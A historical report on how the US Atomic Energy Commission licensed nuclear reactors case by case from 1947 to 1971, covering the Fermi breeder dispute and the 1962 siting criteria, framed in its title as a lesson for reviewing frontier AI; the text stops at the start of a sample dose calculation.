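# Reactor licensing before written design criteria, 1947–1971, and what it suggests for reviewing frontier AI

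## How a reactor licence was decided

From the late 1940s until 1971, the United States approved nuclear reactors one at a time. Staff at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency in charge of nuclear technology, and a committee of outside experts studied each proposal separately. Between them they judged whether that reactor would be safe enough at that site. They had few general technical standards to go by. In November 1965 the AEC released a first draft of such standards, 27 short statements that grew into the General Design Criteria. In 1967 it published a longer set of 70, still a proposal, as interim guidance. The first binding criteria came in 1971.

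### The hazard

A power reactor splits uranium atoms and uses the heat to make steam for a turbine. Each split, or fission, produces smaller atoms, many of them radioactive. These fission products build up in the fuel for as long as the reactor runs, and reactor safety mostly consists of keeping them in the fuel.

A reactor still needs cooling after it is shut down. Operators or automatic equipment can stop fission quickly by inserting control rods, which absorb the neutrons that keep the reaction going, but the fission products already in the fuel continue to decay and give off heat. Walker (1992), in *Containing the Atom*, a history of AEC regulation from 1963 to 1971, puts this decay heat at about 7 percent of the reactor's earlier power at the moment of shutdown. A reactor running at 1,000 megawatts still produces 70 megawatts just after it stops, according to Engineering Library's *Decay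 Heat*. The rate falls below 1 percent within a day, according to Touran (2011), so the need for cooling is greatest at the start.

Water normally flows through the core and carries away its heat. By the mid-1960s, safety experts worried most about a loss-of-coolant accident, in which a break drains this water faster than the plant can replace it. The control rods go in and fission stops, but decay heat continues, and in the worst case the core overheats within seconds. The fuel may then melt, which could set off further events that release radioactivity from the plant.

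Several barriers stood between the fission products and the public. The fuel pellets and their cladding, the metal tubes around them, would hold back a good part of the fission products, though nobody was sure how much. The closed cooling system surrounded the fuel and included the pressure vessel, a steel container three to ten inches thick that held the core. The containment enclosed all of this in a strong, nearly leaktight building of steel and concrete, sometimes twenty storeys high. A loss-of-coolant accident begins with a hole in the cooling system, and the heat that follows damages the cladding, so much depended on the containment and on the emergency core cooling system, which was meant to put water back on the core in time. Engineers called such equipment engineered safeguards. The other way to protect the public was to build far from cities.

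Murphy, in *Atomic Safety and Licensing Boards*, cites the best-known estimate of the harm a reactor accident could do, which staff of Brookhaven National Laboratory and others made for Congress in 1957. On the most pessimistic assumptions, an accident might kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion in damage. The Brookhaven group thought a major release of radioactivity very unlikely, with a chance between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year. That range spans a factor of ten thousand, which made it a poor basis for deciding on any particular plant.

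Engineers could not fully test some safety systems under accident conditions, and designs were changing faster than operating experience accumulated. Walker writes that the licensing agency relied on experience with earlier plants, experiments with test reactors and engineering judgment. Its officials were confident in the plants they approved, but they told Congress that they could not rule out a serious accident.

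### The AEC's double duty

Congress created the AEC in 1946, mainly to make nuclear weapons. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* opened nuclear power to private companies and set up a programme to encourage "widespread participation" in peaceful atomic energy, as far as national defence and public health and safety allowed. It also made the AEC responsible for licensing the reactors. The AEC's five commissioners, who decided by majority vote, therefore had to help the industry grow and also rule on whether its plants were safe.

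The AEC's commissioners felt pressure to promote nuclear power. One of them, Willard Libby, warned in 1955 that it might be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". Walker and Wellock (2010) conclude in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* that the AEC put its military and promotional work ahead of regulation, and that the public slowly lost trust in it on safety as a result. Still, the commissioners had a commercial reason to care about safety, since one bad accident could have destroyed the industry.

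The AEC tried to partly separate regulation from its other work without splitting the agency. Until 1961, the regulatory staff, led by a lawyer named Harold Price, worked under the general manager who ran the AEC's other programmes. That year the AEC had Price report directly to the commissioners, who still oversaw both. Price and the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, remarked in 1970 that the agency had been saying since 1955 that a separate regulator might be appropriate "in five or ten years". Congress and the president broke up the AEC in 1975.

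### Two approvals and one test

A company had to get a construction permit, based on a preliminary design, and then apply for an operating licence once it had built the plant. The standard for both decisions was "reasonable assurance", but it required different things at each stage.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961) is the clearest account of the difference between a construction permit and an operating licence. Three labour unions had challenged the permit for the Fermi reactor, near Detroit, and the justices had to decide how sure the AEC must be before it let a company start building. The AEC's regulation allowed it to issue a permit on incomplete information, provided the information gave reasonable assurance that a plant "of the general type proposed" could run at that site "without undue risk to the health and safety of the public".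 For an operating licence, the final design had to provide that assurance. The majority accepted that the finding for a construction permit could be more tentative, reasoning that reactor technology was moving fast and engineers might solve a problem while building the plant.

Justice William Douglas, dissenting, thought this got the order backwards. Once a company had spent millions, he wrote, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant", and no agency wants to be responsible for a white elephant. The majority answered that the law forbade the AEC to consider money already spent, and that the company was building at its own risk. Seven years later, Arthur Murphy, a Columbia law professor who sat on the AEC's licensing boards, made a similar practical point. By then, many proposed plants cost more than $100 million. Murphy treated the construction permit as the critical stage because he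 expected both sides to be under considerable pressure not to interfere lightly with a plant once it was built.

Neither Congress nor the AEC said how much risk was undue. C. Rogers McCullough, who chaired the outside experts' committee, told Congress in 1956 that finding the hazard acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment". Walker and Wellock attribute the lack of general standards to the state of the technology. Engineers did not yet know, for instance, how radiation would affect reactor materials over time, and the AEC wanted companies to try a variety of designs. So it decided each application on its own facts, which this report calls case-by-case review.

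Murphy also suspected a political motive. He imagined the reaction if the commissioners announced that a one-in-a-billion chance of making part of Queens uninhabitable was acceptable. It was easier for everyone to call such an accident incredible. This explanation would hold for longer than the technical one, because engineers could learn how steel behaves from more years of running reactors, but nobody could learn from them how much risk to accept.

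### An application in 1964

Walker describes the whole process as it stood in 1964, when it had grown well beyond the two steps in the act. Before any formal filing, a utility considering a reactor met informally with the regulatory staff to discuss possible sites. The staff explained what it looked for in population density, geology, earthquake risk, weather and water, and what an application should contain. The utility then chose a site and applied for a construction permit. If the application lacked necessary information, the staff returned it. Otherwise, the staff entered it on the docket and the official review began.

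Most of the application consisted of the company's own analysis of the plant's safety, called a preliminary hazards summary report and later renamed a safety analysis report by the AEC. In 1964 the Division of Reactor Licensing had 32 engineers to review these reports. They examined the site, the design methods and calculations, the containment and other safety systems, the power supply, and the plans for fuel and waste. They also considered whether the company had the skill and the money to build the plant and run it safely. They did not expect a complete design of the safety systems at this stage.

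The staff usually found something missing or something they disagreed with. According to Murphy, they then sent letters with questions, the company amended its application in reply, and the two sides met informally to resolve what remained. Peter Morris, who later headed the division, told an industry meeting in 1967 that his staff could clear an uncontested "perfect application" within seven months, but that the AEC never saw one.

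The company and the staff decided much of the outcome in these exchanges. In theory a company could take a disagreement with the staff to a public hearing, but Murphy reports that by 1968 none had ever gone ahead over the staff's objection. The two sides settled their differences first and then supported the same application at the hearing. A reader of the record could see the final design, but probably not how hard the company had resisted a change or what had persuaded the staff to drop a point.

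While the staff worked, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) conducted its own review. Its fifteen part-time members were outside experts, mostly from universities, national laboratories and other research institutions. The commissioners appointed them for four-year terms and excluded current employees of the nuclear industry. A subcommittee first examined each application and questioned the staff and the company. The full committee, which usually met for three days a month, then reviewed the application, focusing mostly on new features. It met in private and kept no transcript. Some applicants compared the experience to defending a doctoral dissertation.

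The ACRS then sent its conclusion to the AEC's chairman in a letter, often with a list of matters for the company to resolve before the plant could operate. Congress had required the committee to publish these letters since 1957. Murphy found that they gave little reasoning beyond the conclusion, though they sometimes named subjects for further study. The staff took the letter into account but did not have to follow it. By Murphy's count, the AEC had departed from the committee's view only twice by 1968, once to grant a permit for the Fermi reactor and once over a proposed plant at Bodega Bay, California, which the ACRS had found acceptable. So few disagreements might mean that the staff and the committee had independently reached the same answers, but they talked to each other throughout, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two isolated reviews would have been.

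The staff also asked other agencies for advice, including the Geological Survey and the Weather Bureau, and then wrote its safety evaluation for the hearing. Congress required a public hearing on every construction permit, even if nobody opposed it. Since 1962, a three-member licensing board had conducted these hearings for the AEC, with an expert in legal procedure as chairman and two technical members. The AEC gave at least thirty days' notice of the hearing and published the staff's evaluation and the ACRS letter beforehand. After the notice, staff who had worked on the case could discuss it with the board or the commissioners only on the public record.

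Opponents could take part in full as intervenors, or simply make a statement. Without them, a hearing was a fairly quiet affair. The staff and the company put in the application, its amendments and their safety analyses, and as a rule had little to add. The board then asked questions, often at length, about unclear passages and apparent inconsistencies. At the end it had to make several findings:

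- The company had described the proposed design and its main safety features.
- It would supply any missing information later, and that information could reasonably wait.
- It had a research programme for safety features that still needed development.
- There was reasonable assurance that the open safety questions would have answers by the time construction ended, and that the plant could run at that site without undue risk.

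Board members disagreed about how much review their findings required. Some thought it was enough to check that the staff had done its job. Others felt they could not sign the findings without their own extensive technical review, which would have been the third for the same plant. In 1965 an outside panel on licensing procedures urged the AEC to stop boards from doing these extra reviews, and the AEC largely agreed for uncontested cases.

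The board's decision took effect on a set date unless the commissioners chose to review it, either on their own initiative or at a party's request. They sometimes asked for more information. Anyone still dissatisfied could appeal to the federal courts. If the application was approved, Price issued the permit and the company could build.

The second approval repeated many of these steps. During construction, the company filed a final hazards summary report with the completed design and operating plans, and the staff and the ACRS reviewed the plant again. This time a hearing was optional. The AEC often first issued a provisional licence of up to eighteen months, which capped the reactor's power until the staff had seen how it performed.

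The 1965 panel found that a utility should allow at least a year between choosing a site and getting its construction permit. The industry complained about the wait and about not knowing what the reviewers would ask for. One observer compared the applicant to a rider starting a cross-country race in fog, on a course he had never ridden.

### Rules, guidance and judgments about one plant

Some of that uncertainty came from the mixed legal standing of the AEC's documents. The regulation on reasonable assurance was binding on every company it covered, but it set only a procedure and a broad aim. An engineer could not have used it to work out how many pumps an emergency cooling system needed.

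Published guidance was more specific and less strict. The Atomic Energy Commission included *Reactor Site Criteria* (1962) in its regulations but introduced it as a "guide", and Murphy read nearly all of its criteria as guidelines. A company could win approval for a site with poor physical characteristics if the reactor's design included enough engineered safeguards to compensate.

Some judgments applied to a single plant, for example that a particular containment was strong enough for a particular reactor. If the AEC made such a point a condition of the permit, it bound only that company. The next applicant could study the decision for clues, but the reviewers might reach a different conclusion about a different design or site.

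The General Design Criteria started as guidance and became a rule. In the Atomic Energy Commission's *Proposed Amendment to 10 CFR 50* (1967), the staff described the 1965 draft as largely a statement of principles it already used to review applications. It wrote that the 70 criteria of 1967 "would not add any new requirements". They were meant to help each company write its principal design criteria, the commitments it made for its own plant. A company could add or omit criteria, but it was supposed to justify any departure. Once the Commission accepted a plant's own criteria, they would become part of its construction permit, so guidance that a company had adopted could become binding on it.

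The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) adopted the final version, which GlobalSpec's *Nuclear Safety* reprints under the date 1971, as Appendix A to Part 50 of its regulations. Under the appendix, the criteria "establish the minimum requirements" for the principal design criteria of water-cooled plants similar in design and location to those the AEC had already approved.

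## 1947–1961: the first reviews and the dispute over the Fermi reactor

The AEC began reviewing reactors when nearly all of them belonged to the government. In June 1947 it set up the Reactor Safeguard Committee, a group of outside experts that later became the ACRS, to examine the hazards of its own reactors. The physicist Edward Teller chaired the committee for six years, and friends who wanted faster progress called it the Committee for Reactor Prevention.

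Teller thought the committee could not wait for engineers to learn from accidents. An error in an aeroplane's safety equipment might kill 150 people, he reasoned, but an error that released a reactor's radioactivity could endanger a whole city, so designs had to be tested on paper. According to *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), a history of nuclear regulation up to 1962, the committee asked designers to imagine the worst possible accident and to include equipment that would prevent it. Members then tried to think of a plausible accident that was worse. If they could, they judged the designers' analysis inadequate.

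The first engineer on the committee objected that safeguards should be based on experience, and that reactors were too new to have provided any. He resigned after one meeting, citing other duties. He had a point, since a design could pass because nobody in the room had thought of an accident it couldn't withstand. But reviewers had no better method, and they could use this one on any design, however new.

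By 1951 the AEC required the designers of each planned reactor to write a hazards summary report. They had to describe the reactor and its safety mechanisms, list every known hazard, and show the calculations and assumptions behind their conclusions. They also had to estimate how much radioactivity a failure might release and what damage the release would do, and to describe the site, including any important industry or defence installations nearby.

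### Distance and containment

The committee did have one numerical rule, which Mazuzan and Walker date to 1948 at the latest. It set the radius of a controlled exclusion area around the reactor:

R = 0.01 × √P

Here R is the radius in miles and P is the reactor's thermal power (heat output) in kilowatts. The committee assumed an accident in which half of the fission products escaped and drifted away as a cloud, with no containment building to stop them. It allowed for weather and for the time people would need to leave. A person at the edge of the area would still receive 300 roentgens to the whole body, which Mazuzan and Walker call an extremely severe dose, so people well outside the boundary could also be harmed.

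People could live in the "hazard area" outside it, but the committee wanted no large towns or important industrial centres there. The committee had no formula for the size of this area, because the danger in each direction depended on local weather, terrain, water and earthquake risk.

For a research reactor of 10 kilowatts, the formula gives a radius of about 0.03 miles, or 170 feet, which a university could accommodate. At 10 megawatts the radius is one mile. A commercial plant that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, enough for about 1,000 megawatts of electricity, would need a radius of 17.3 miles, or an area of more than 900 square miles. The radius grows with the square root of power, so doubling the power doubles the area. Utilities wanted to build close to their customers to save on transmission lines, and could hardly have done so under this rule.

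General Electric got around the problem at West Milton, New York, where it was designing a reactor for the navy's submarine programme. The site was only 25 to 30 miles from Albany, Schenectady and Troy, so the designers enclosed the reactor in a large steel containment. The formula's main assumption was that the cloud would reach the neighbours, and a containment that held would prevent that. Designers of a research reactor near Chicago and of the Shippingport power plant in Pennsylvania also used containment. From then on, American power reactors had it, with a few exceptions such as experimental reactors at remote sites and some gas-cooled designs.

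Nobody calculated how many miles of isolation a containment could replace. The AEC's general manager, Kenneth Fields, told Congress in 1956 that safe containment would probably replace or supplement isolation. Commissioner Willard Libby wrote to a senator soon afterwards that there would still be a "reasonable distance" between a reactor and major population centres. The AEC had replaced a crude number with a more sensible but unquantified idea, and it continued to judge each site separately.

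### A reactor on a campus

North Carolina State College wanted to put a reactor in the middle of a busy campus, and the AEC was eager to see the first civilian reactor built. The committee worried about a runaway chain reaction, fire, earthquakes, sabotage, and leaks during normal operation. The college chose a type of reactor whose physics strongly limited any runaway reaction, according to *Ensuring Safety in the First Temple of the Atom*, an account by the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the AEC's licensing work. Supporters considered the design "student-proof". The college also added interlocks and very dense concrete shielding.

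The college could not commit its money without an early approval, but it did not yet have a detailed design for the AEC to approve. There was no licensing law for this kind of reactor, so the AEC worked through a contract. Once the college had dealt with the most important safety questions, the AEC promised to supply enriched uranium, and construction could begin. The AEC held back the fuel until the college had resolved the remaining questions and the plant had passed a final inspection. The reactor first sustained a chain reaction in September 1953, a year before the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 set up the two-step licence.

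Under the 1946 law the government owned all fissionable material, so the college could finish its building and still have no fuel. The AEC later hired Clifford Beck, the physicist who had started the project, and by the end of 1956 he was in charge of the agency's hazard reviews.

### The first licensing rules

After the 1954 act opened reactors to private companies, Harold Price and a small group of lawyers and technical staff had to write the rules quickly. They showed drafts to industry groups in March 1955 and issued the most important regulations that year and in early 1956. Price told the commissioners that his group had adapted the list of required safety information from what the Reactor Safeguard Committee already collected. A company also had to show it had the skill and money for the project. Members of Congress feared that a company short of money might take shortcuts in construction.

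The rules gave much less detail about what would count as a good answer. Mazuzan and Walker conclude that the AEC had to rely on its technical appraisals to judge applications. In 1955 the new hazards staff had one reactor engineer, one reactor physicist and two secretaries. It grew to fourteen professionals within about a year.

The rules also let the AEC issue a conditional construction permit on incomplete information. Fields told Congress in 1956 that the AEC would probably have to issue one for every demonstration power reactor over the next few years.

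There were good technical reasons to leave out design standards. Engineers had been using boilers and pressure vessels for more than a century before the American Society of Mechanical Engineers adopted its first code for them in 1915. Even with that experience, the society did not add a nuclear section to the code until 1963, eight years after it set up a committee on reactor vessels. Other reactor parts had no such history. In 1957 C. Rogers McCullough, the ACRS chairman, said that engineers did not fully understand how metals behaved under stress in a reactor or how hot water would react with the metals in the core, and that they were unsure how to clean up a large area after an accident.

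The AEC was also reluctant to regulate. Many in the agency shared Libby's fear that unnecessary rules would kill nuclear power at birth. The 1954 act required the AEC to impose on developmental reactors only the minimum regulation consistent with public safety. Kenneth Nichols, Fields's predecessor as general manager, told the commissioners in 1955 that the idea was "to get into the licensee's business as little as possible".

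The two motives are hard to separate because both were reasons to write fewer rules, but the licensing of reactor operators is one case where they can be told apart. Operators could be tested and medically examined before reactor designs were settled, yet the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, opposed the requirement in 1954 as too burdensome. Members of Congress insisted on it. The following year Strauss suggested asking them to repeal it, but Price dissuaded him by pointing out that the rule would at first affect only four people, all at North Carolina State. Strauss's opposition looks more like a general dislike of regulation than a worry about immature technology.

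### The Fermi reactor and the committee's doubts

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group led by Detroit Edison, applied to build a 100-megawatt electric plant, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, on Lake Erie. The site was seven miles from Monroe, a city of 20,000, and about thirty miles from both Detroit and Toledo. For an assumed heat output of about 300 megawatts, the old formula would have required an exclusion radius of 5.5 miles, or 94 square miles of land, but the company's tract covered about 1.4 square miles.

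The Fermi plant was also the most technically ambitious proposal in the first round of the AEC's demonstration programme. Most power reactors use a material such as water to slow the neutrons that cause fission. The Fermi plant was a fast breeder, which leaves the neutrons fast and uses the spare ones to turn ordinary uranium around the core into plutonium. The designers expected it to make at least as much new fuel as it used.

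Liquid sodium would carry heat out of the core. Sodium transfers heat well and stays liquid at high temperatures without high pressure, but it can burn or explode if it touches air or water. The designers therefore put a second sodium loop between the radioactive sodium in the core and the water in the steam generators. If a steam generator leaked, the sodium that reacted with the water would not be radioactive. A gastight steel containment would surround the core and the first loop.

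The reviewers worried most about how the core would behave as it heated up. In a stable reactor, rising temperature lowers reactivity, the tendency of the chain reaction to grow, which helps bring the power back down. EBR-I, the AEC's small experimental breeder in Idaho, had shown the opposite effect under some conditions. On 29 November 1955, scientists were studying this effect in a test they knew might melt the fuel. The operator misunderstood an order and used the slower of two ways to insert the control rods. A scientist noticed and hit the fast shutdown control. The episode took about two seconds, and part of the core melted. Analysts later blamed fuel rods that had bowed in the heat.

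Melted fuel in a fast reactor might also collect into a new critical mass, enough fuel close together to restart the chain reaction. In March 1956 a physicist working for the company described three hypothetical accidents to an ACRS subcommittee. In one, the sodium boiled away and the surrounding material compressed the core, releasing as much energy as five tons of TNT. In another, part of the fuel melted and fell to the bottom, and the rest of the core dropped on top of it. He had not yet calculated how much energy this second accident would release.

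The ACRS sent its conclusions to Fields on 6 June. It knew of no facts or calculations showing that the reactor would be unsafe at the site. But it found "insufficient information available at this time" to give assurance that the plant could run there without public hazard. It doubted that the company could get the evidence before its planned start in 1959 or 1960 unless the AEC expanded its own research. It could not say whether even the expanded research would be enough.

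The committee wanted proof that the Fermi design could not have the instability seen in Idaho. It asked for experiments on whether falling fuel could suddenly form a critical mass, and for better evidence that the containment would survive. If this work was impossible or did not settle the containment question, the committee wanted the AEC to make EBR-II, a larger experimental breeder still being designed, a true prototype of the Fermi plant.

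The members all endorsed the letter but were not equally worried. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard engineering professor who led the subcommittee on fast reactors, put his own confidence in the experimental programme at about 95 percent and some colleagues' as low as 50. The members had seen the same evidence, and there was no agreed level of confidence that a reactor had to reach.

Brooks also wrote to the committee's secretary that experiments could answer the questions people had already thought to ask, but new technologies always produced surprises, sometimes from apparently trivial details. He thought a prototype was the way to find them. He did not know whether the AEC should issue the construction permit. He believed the committee should judge the hazard conservatively, and the commissioners should then decide what chance of an accident they would accept for a project of national importance.

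### A confidential letter and a conditional permit

The AEC treated the committee's letter as an internal document, but Price gave the company a copy in mid-June. On 28 June Strauss told a congressional subcommittee that he planned to attend the groundbreaking on 8 August, although the AEC had not yet decided whether to allow construction. The next day Commissioner Thomas Murray, who often clashed with Strauss, read the letter's conclusions into the record while asking for more research money.

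Senator Clinton Anderson chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress. He asked for the full letter. The AEC sent it with a request to keep it "administratively confidential", and Anderson's staff sent it back. The AEC also refused to give the letter to the governor of Michigan. Its officials argued that advisers would lose their independence if their advice became public during a review. The concern was reasonable in general, but here the applicant had the letter. When the commissioners learned in October that Price had shared the letter, they released it and told Congress that asking for confidentiality had been a mistake.

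Meanwhile the company had amended its application and promised many of the tests the ACRS wanted. Price's staff agreed that there was not yet enough information to show that the plant could operate safely, but they thought the answers would come in time and that the containment could hold the worst accident they considered credible. On 1 August Price told the commissioners that everyone agreed on what the known problems were but differed in how optimistic they were about solving them.

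When Murray asked, McCullough said the ACRS had not changed its views, and Murray opposed the permit. Commissioner Harold Vance supported it, while admitting that "it may be some time before reasonable assurance can be obtained". He thought that waiting might delay a very important programme and that the chances of solving the problems were good.

Vance's remark is awkward for the AEC because its own rule required reasonable assurance even for a conditional permit. He may have meant the stronger assurance needed to operate the plant, but he did not say so. The commissioners voted three to one in favour and issued the permit on 4 August. Murray wanted the press release to mention the split vote, but his colleagues refused.

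Murphy later counted this as a departure from the ACRS's view. But a week after the vote, McCullough told his committee that the AEC had not gone against its advice, since the AEC had tied the project to further research. He called the result "temporarily a happy solution". Both readings are defensible, because in its letter the committee had concentrated on whether the plant could operate safely and had not told the AEC to refuse a construction permit.

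### The unions' challenge

On 31 August three labour unions with many members around Detroit and Toledo asked the AEC to suspend the permit and hold a hearing. Safety was one of their reasons, but they also favoured publicly owned power, 1956 was an election year, and Anderson had encouraged Walter Reuther, the head of the United Automobile Workers, to intervene. Still, the unions supported nuclear power, and Reuther said they would welcome this plant if it proved safe.

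The hearing ran on and off from January to August 1957 while construction continued. It was the first public examination of a reactor's safety. The unions struggled to find expert witnesses after Price warned AEC consultants that testifying voluntarily might violate conflict-of-interest laws. Fields later narrowed the warning, but no nuclear expert volunteered to testify for the unions, so their lawyer, Benjamin Sigal, had to build much of his case by cross-examination. Four ACRS members told him that research had progressed but that they still stood by the 1956 letter.

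The physicist Hans Bethe, a consultant to the company, gave the best technical argument for going ahead. He proposed making the reactor's power oscillate slightly at 50 to 100 megawatts, which he said would reveal an instability long before it appeared at, say, 300 megawatts. If he was right, some of the most useful evidence about the plant would be available only after it was built. Manson Benedict of the ACRS accepted that such tests could work, but he wanted to know what had caused the trouble in Idaho before anyone tried them at Lagoona Beach.

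During the hearing, the AEC signed a contract to give the company up to $4.45 million in research and other help, but said the contract did not prejudge the licence. Sigal called the arrangement a conflict of interest, and the Joint Committee declined to authorise the money. That summer, partly in response to the dispute, Congress began requiring the public ACRS letters and hearings described earlier, but it did not tell the AEC what a safe design had to achieve.

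The commissioners upheld the permit in December 1958 and again, in a final decision, in May 1959. Sigal argued that their own rule required reasonable assurance of safe operation before construction, and that they had found only a good prospect of getting it later. He also warned, as Justice Douglas later would, that the money spent on the plant, which the company expected to be about $43 million, would create pressure to let it run. The commissioners replied that the company was taking the risk "with its eyes wide open", and that they would not license operation until they had satisfactory answers to the ACRS's questions. They also expected that developing the design would help remove the doubts.

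This was a fair answer to any claim the company might make on the AEC. It was less convincing about the pressure on the AEC itself, which had chosen the project for its demonstration programme and promised it help. Waiting for the operating licence also meant losing the chance to ask for a prototype somewhere remote before construction. Once the reactor was built near Detroit, the AEC could only demand changes or refuse to let it run.

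In June 1960 a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 for the unions. The majority held that the AEC had to make the same safety finding before construction as before operation, and that it needed compelling reasons to allow a reactor near so many people. The Supreme Court reversed 7–2 on 12 June 1961, accepting a more tentative finding for construction permits. The justices deferred to the AEC's reading of its own rule and took Congress's failure to change the procedure as acceptance. Anderson had already objected to that argument, explaining that his committee had held back its criticism because the case was in court.

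The justices did not decide whether the Fermi reactor was safe. Archibald Cox, who argued the case for the government, had told Anderson that the law gave courts no power to second-guess the AEC on such questions. As Mazuzan and Walker report, he recognised that the agency could therefore make mistakes "which no one else can correct". He still thought Congress had chosen correctly, because he expected courts to misjudge reactor safety more often than the AEC would.

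## 1959–1962: turning judgments about sites into numbers

While the Fermi dispute was still before the AEC, its commissioners began to ask how their experts decided that a site was good enough. The question came up in October 1958 over a small power reactor planned for Elk River, Minnesota. The applicant had estimated the harm if the core melted and radioactive iodine leaked out. A person who stayed at the plant boundary for eight hours, in the path of the cloud, would receive 4,800 rems to the thyroid. (The rem measures radiation dose by its biological effect. The thyroid, a gland in the neck, collects iodine.)

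According to Mazuzan and Walker, the staff and the ACRS worried that accepting this figure "may imply approval of a standard which is much too high". They recommended the site anyway, on conditions that included a larger exclusion area and a containment that met its specified leak rate. The commissioners asked the ACRS to compare Elk River with three reactors it had already accepted. The committee replied that it had applied a consistent philosophy to all of them, but the commissioners still wanted written guidelines.

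### The failed draft of 1959

Clifford Beck's hazards staff drew up a list of site factors, and the AEC published it as a proposed rule in May 1959. Every reactor would need an exclusion distance of at least a quarter of a mile, and large ones would need half to three-quarters of a mile. Reactors would be "several miles" from the nearest town, and large ones would be 10 to 20 miles from large cities.

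Utilities criticized the draft as both too vague and too exact. Titus LeClair of Commonwealth Edison asked whether his company's Dresden plant counted as large. He said it was large for 1959 but would look small beside a 500-megawatt plant. James Fairman of Consolidated Edison did not want the industry tied to figures that might soon be out of date. Both objections were reasonable, but they left the AEC little it could write down, so it withdrew the proposal.

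The next demand for written criteria came from Jamestown, New York, which wanted a small Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) reactor. The AEC staff informally turned down the city's site, and local officials complained that the agency was applying requirements that had not existed when they first discussed the project. A table the staff prepared in 1960 puts the original site half a mile from the population centre, with about 1,200 people per square mile nearby. The staff had good reason to reject it, but the city could not have looked up that reason beforehand, and its congressman took an interest. In April 1960 the AEC's chairman, John McCone, promised the Joint Committee that written criteria would come soon.

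### The maximum credible accident

Before Beck could set a distance, he had to choose which accident to plan for. Planning for the worst one imaginable would have put reactors hundreds of miles from populated areas, while assuming that safety equipment would stop every accident would have allowed any site. The staff and the ACRS settled on a standard in between, the maximum credible accident, which they defined as the single equipment failure or operating error whose release of fission products would be at least as dangerous as that from any other believable accident.

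For a water-cooled reactor, they chose a loss-of-coolant accident in which a large pipe breaks completely, the fuel melts, and part of the fuel's radioactivity enters the containment, which holds.

That last assumption mattered most, and the ACRS explained its basis to the Atomic Energy Commission's chairman in October 1960. The committee required the steel parts holding the reactor's pressure to run hot enough that the steel would not be brittle. If they failed, they would then probably tear rather than shatter, and would be less likely to throw fragments through the containment. The committee was "more confident, but not certain" of this, and it called the reasoning behind its assumed release "admittedly loose".

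Critics doubted that anyone could identify such an accident reliably. In *Comments on Site Criteria* (1961), the Atomic Energy Commission's compilation of public responses, members of a research project at the University of Michigan Law School objected that they could not see how to identify a "maximum believable accident" as precisely as the AEC seemed to want. They thought that less severe but likelier accidents might matter more, at least for test reactors. Oak Ridge National Laboratory objected to a separate aim in the draft, that even an accident too unlikely to count as credible should not kill a "catastrophic" number of people. The AEC had not specified which accident it meant or how many deaths would be catastrophic.

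### From a rule to a guide

Beck's new draft, ready in August 1960, based its distances on the radiation dose from the assumed accident. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards agreed in a letter to McCone, *Criteria for Evaluation of Reactor Sites* (1960), that the draft could become a useful technical paper, but would not recommend it as a regulation. In its October letter, the committee argued that the numbers would create a "false sense of positiveness" because nobody could prove them by experiment. It added that official figures might discourage companies from bringing new ideas, or from watching for problems at a site after the AEC had approved it.

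Yet the committee was already using almost the same numbers. Its October letter assumed the same release of fission products as Beck's draft and a similar dose limit. The dispute was mainly about the numbers' legal status. The committee wanted to use them as an aid to judgment and change them from case to case, and it suggested that Beck's staff publish its numbers in journals. That would have kept reviewers flexible but made it harder for applicants to hold them to any standard.

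Beck conceded that the figures were somewhat arbitrary, but he preferred them to a process with no published guidelines. He expected companies to do more research to "beat the system" by proving that their reactors deserved better numbers. In January 1961 he and Price met two committee members and agreed to call the document a guide instead of a rule. The AEC published it for comment that February.

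Most of the 34 formal comments welcomed some form of guidance. Most of the criticism concerned an appendix with a sample calculation and a table of distances. Utilities and manufacturers feared that readers would treat the table as fixed, and that it favoured isolation over engineered safeguards. The Los Angeles water and power department instead asked for more numbers. Japan's industry association, whose members had little land for reactors, pointed out that a federal regulation might bind people whatever the AEC called it.

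The Atomic Industrial Forum, the American industry's association, rewrote the whole document. Its members also worried that the AEC's version gave opponents too many openings to intervene in hearings. Mazuzan and Walker found entire sections of the Forum's text word for word in the final version. The AEC moved reactor design to the top of the list of factors and took out the sample calculation, which it published separately as Technical Information Document 14844 (TID-14844). It refused to drop the extra distance from cities, which the Forum thought had no technical basis.

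The criteria appeared in the Federal Register on 12 April 1962 as Part 100 of the Atomic Energy Commission's regulations. The AEC described them as an "interim guide" because engineers had too little experience to write detailed standards. It encouraged companies to argue that other factors should count.

### Three distances and two doses

Part 100 asked each applicant to work out three distances from an assumed release of fission products:

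- The **exclusion area** is the land around the reactor where the plant's owner controls all activities and can remove people. Normally nobody lives there. A person standing on its boundary for the first two hours of the release must not receive more than 25 rem to the whole body or 300 rem to the thyroid from iodine.
- The **low population zone** surrounds the exclusion area. People may live there, but few enough that the authorities would have a reasonable chance of evacuating or sheltering them. The same two dose limits apply at its outer edge, this time for a person who stays while the entire cloud passes. The AEC set no maximum population.
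- The **population centre distance** runs from the reactor to the nearest edge of a densely populated place with more than about 25,000 residents. It must be at least one and a third times the distance to the outer edge of the low population zone.

The 25 rem whole-body figure came from a recommendation that radiation workers could disregard one accidental dose of that size in their exposure records. The AEC had no comparable source for the 300 rem thyroid figure, which Mazuzan and Walker call completely arbitrary. J. A. Swartout of Oak Ridge argued for 150 rem, because the standards bodies allowed workers' thyroids six times the whole-body dose, and 300 rem was twelve times. The AEC kept 300 rem. It added that both figures were only reference values for comparing sites, not acceptable emergency doses for the public.

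### From a melted core to a distance

*Calculation of Distance Factors for Power and Test Reactor Sites* (TID-14844; DiNunno, Anderson and colleagues, 1962) gives distances for reactors of up to 1,500 megawatts of heat. Its sample calculation starts with a pressurised water reactor that has run long enough for its iodine to reach a steady level. For the low population zone of a 1,500-megawatt reactor, iodine-131, which has a half-life of about eight days, accounts for most of the dose.

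1. **The core.** The reactor holds about 25,100 curies of iodine-131 per megawatt, or 38 million curies in all. (A curie is 37 billion radioactive decays per second.)
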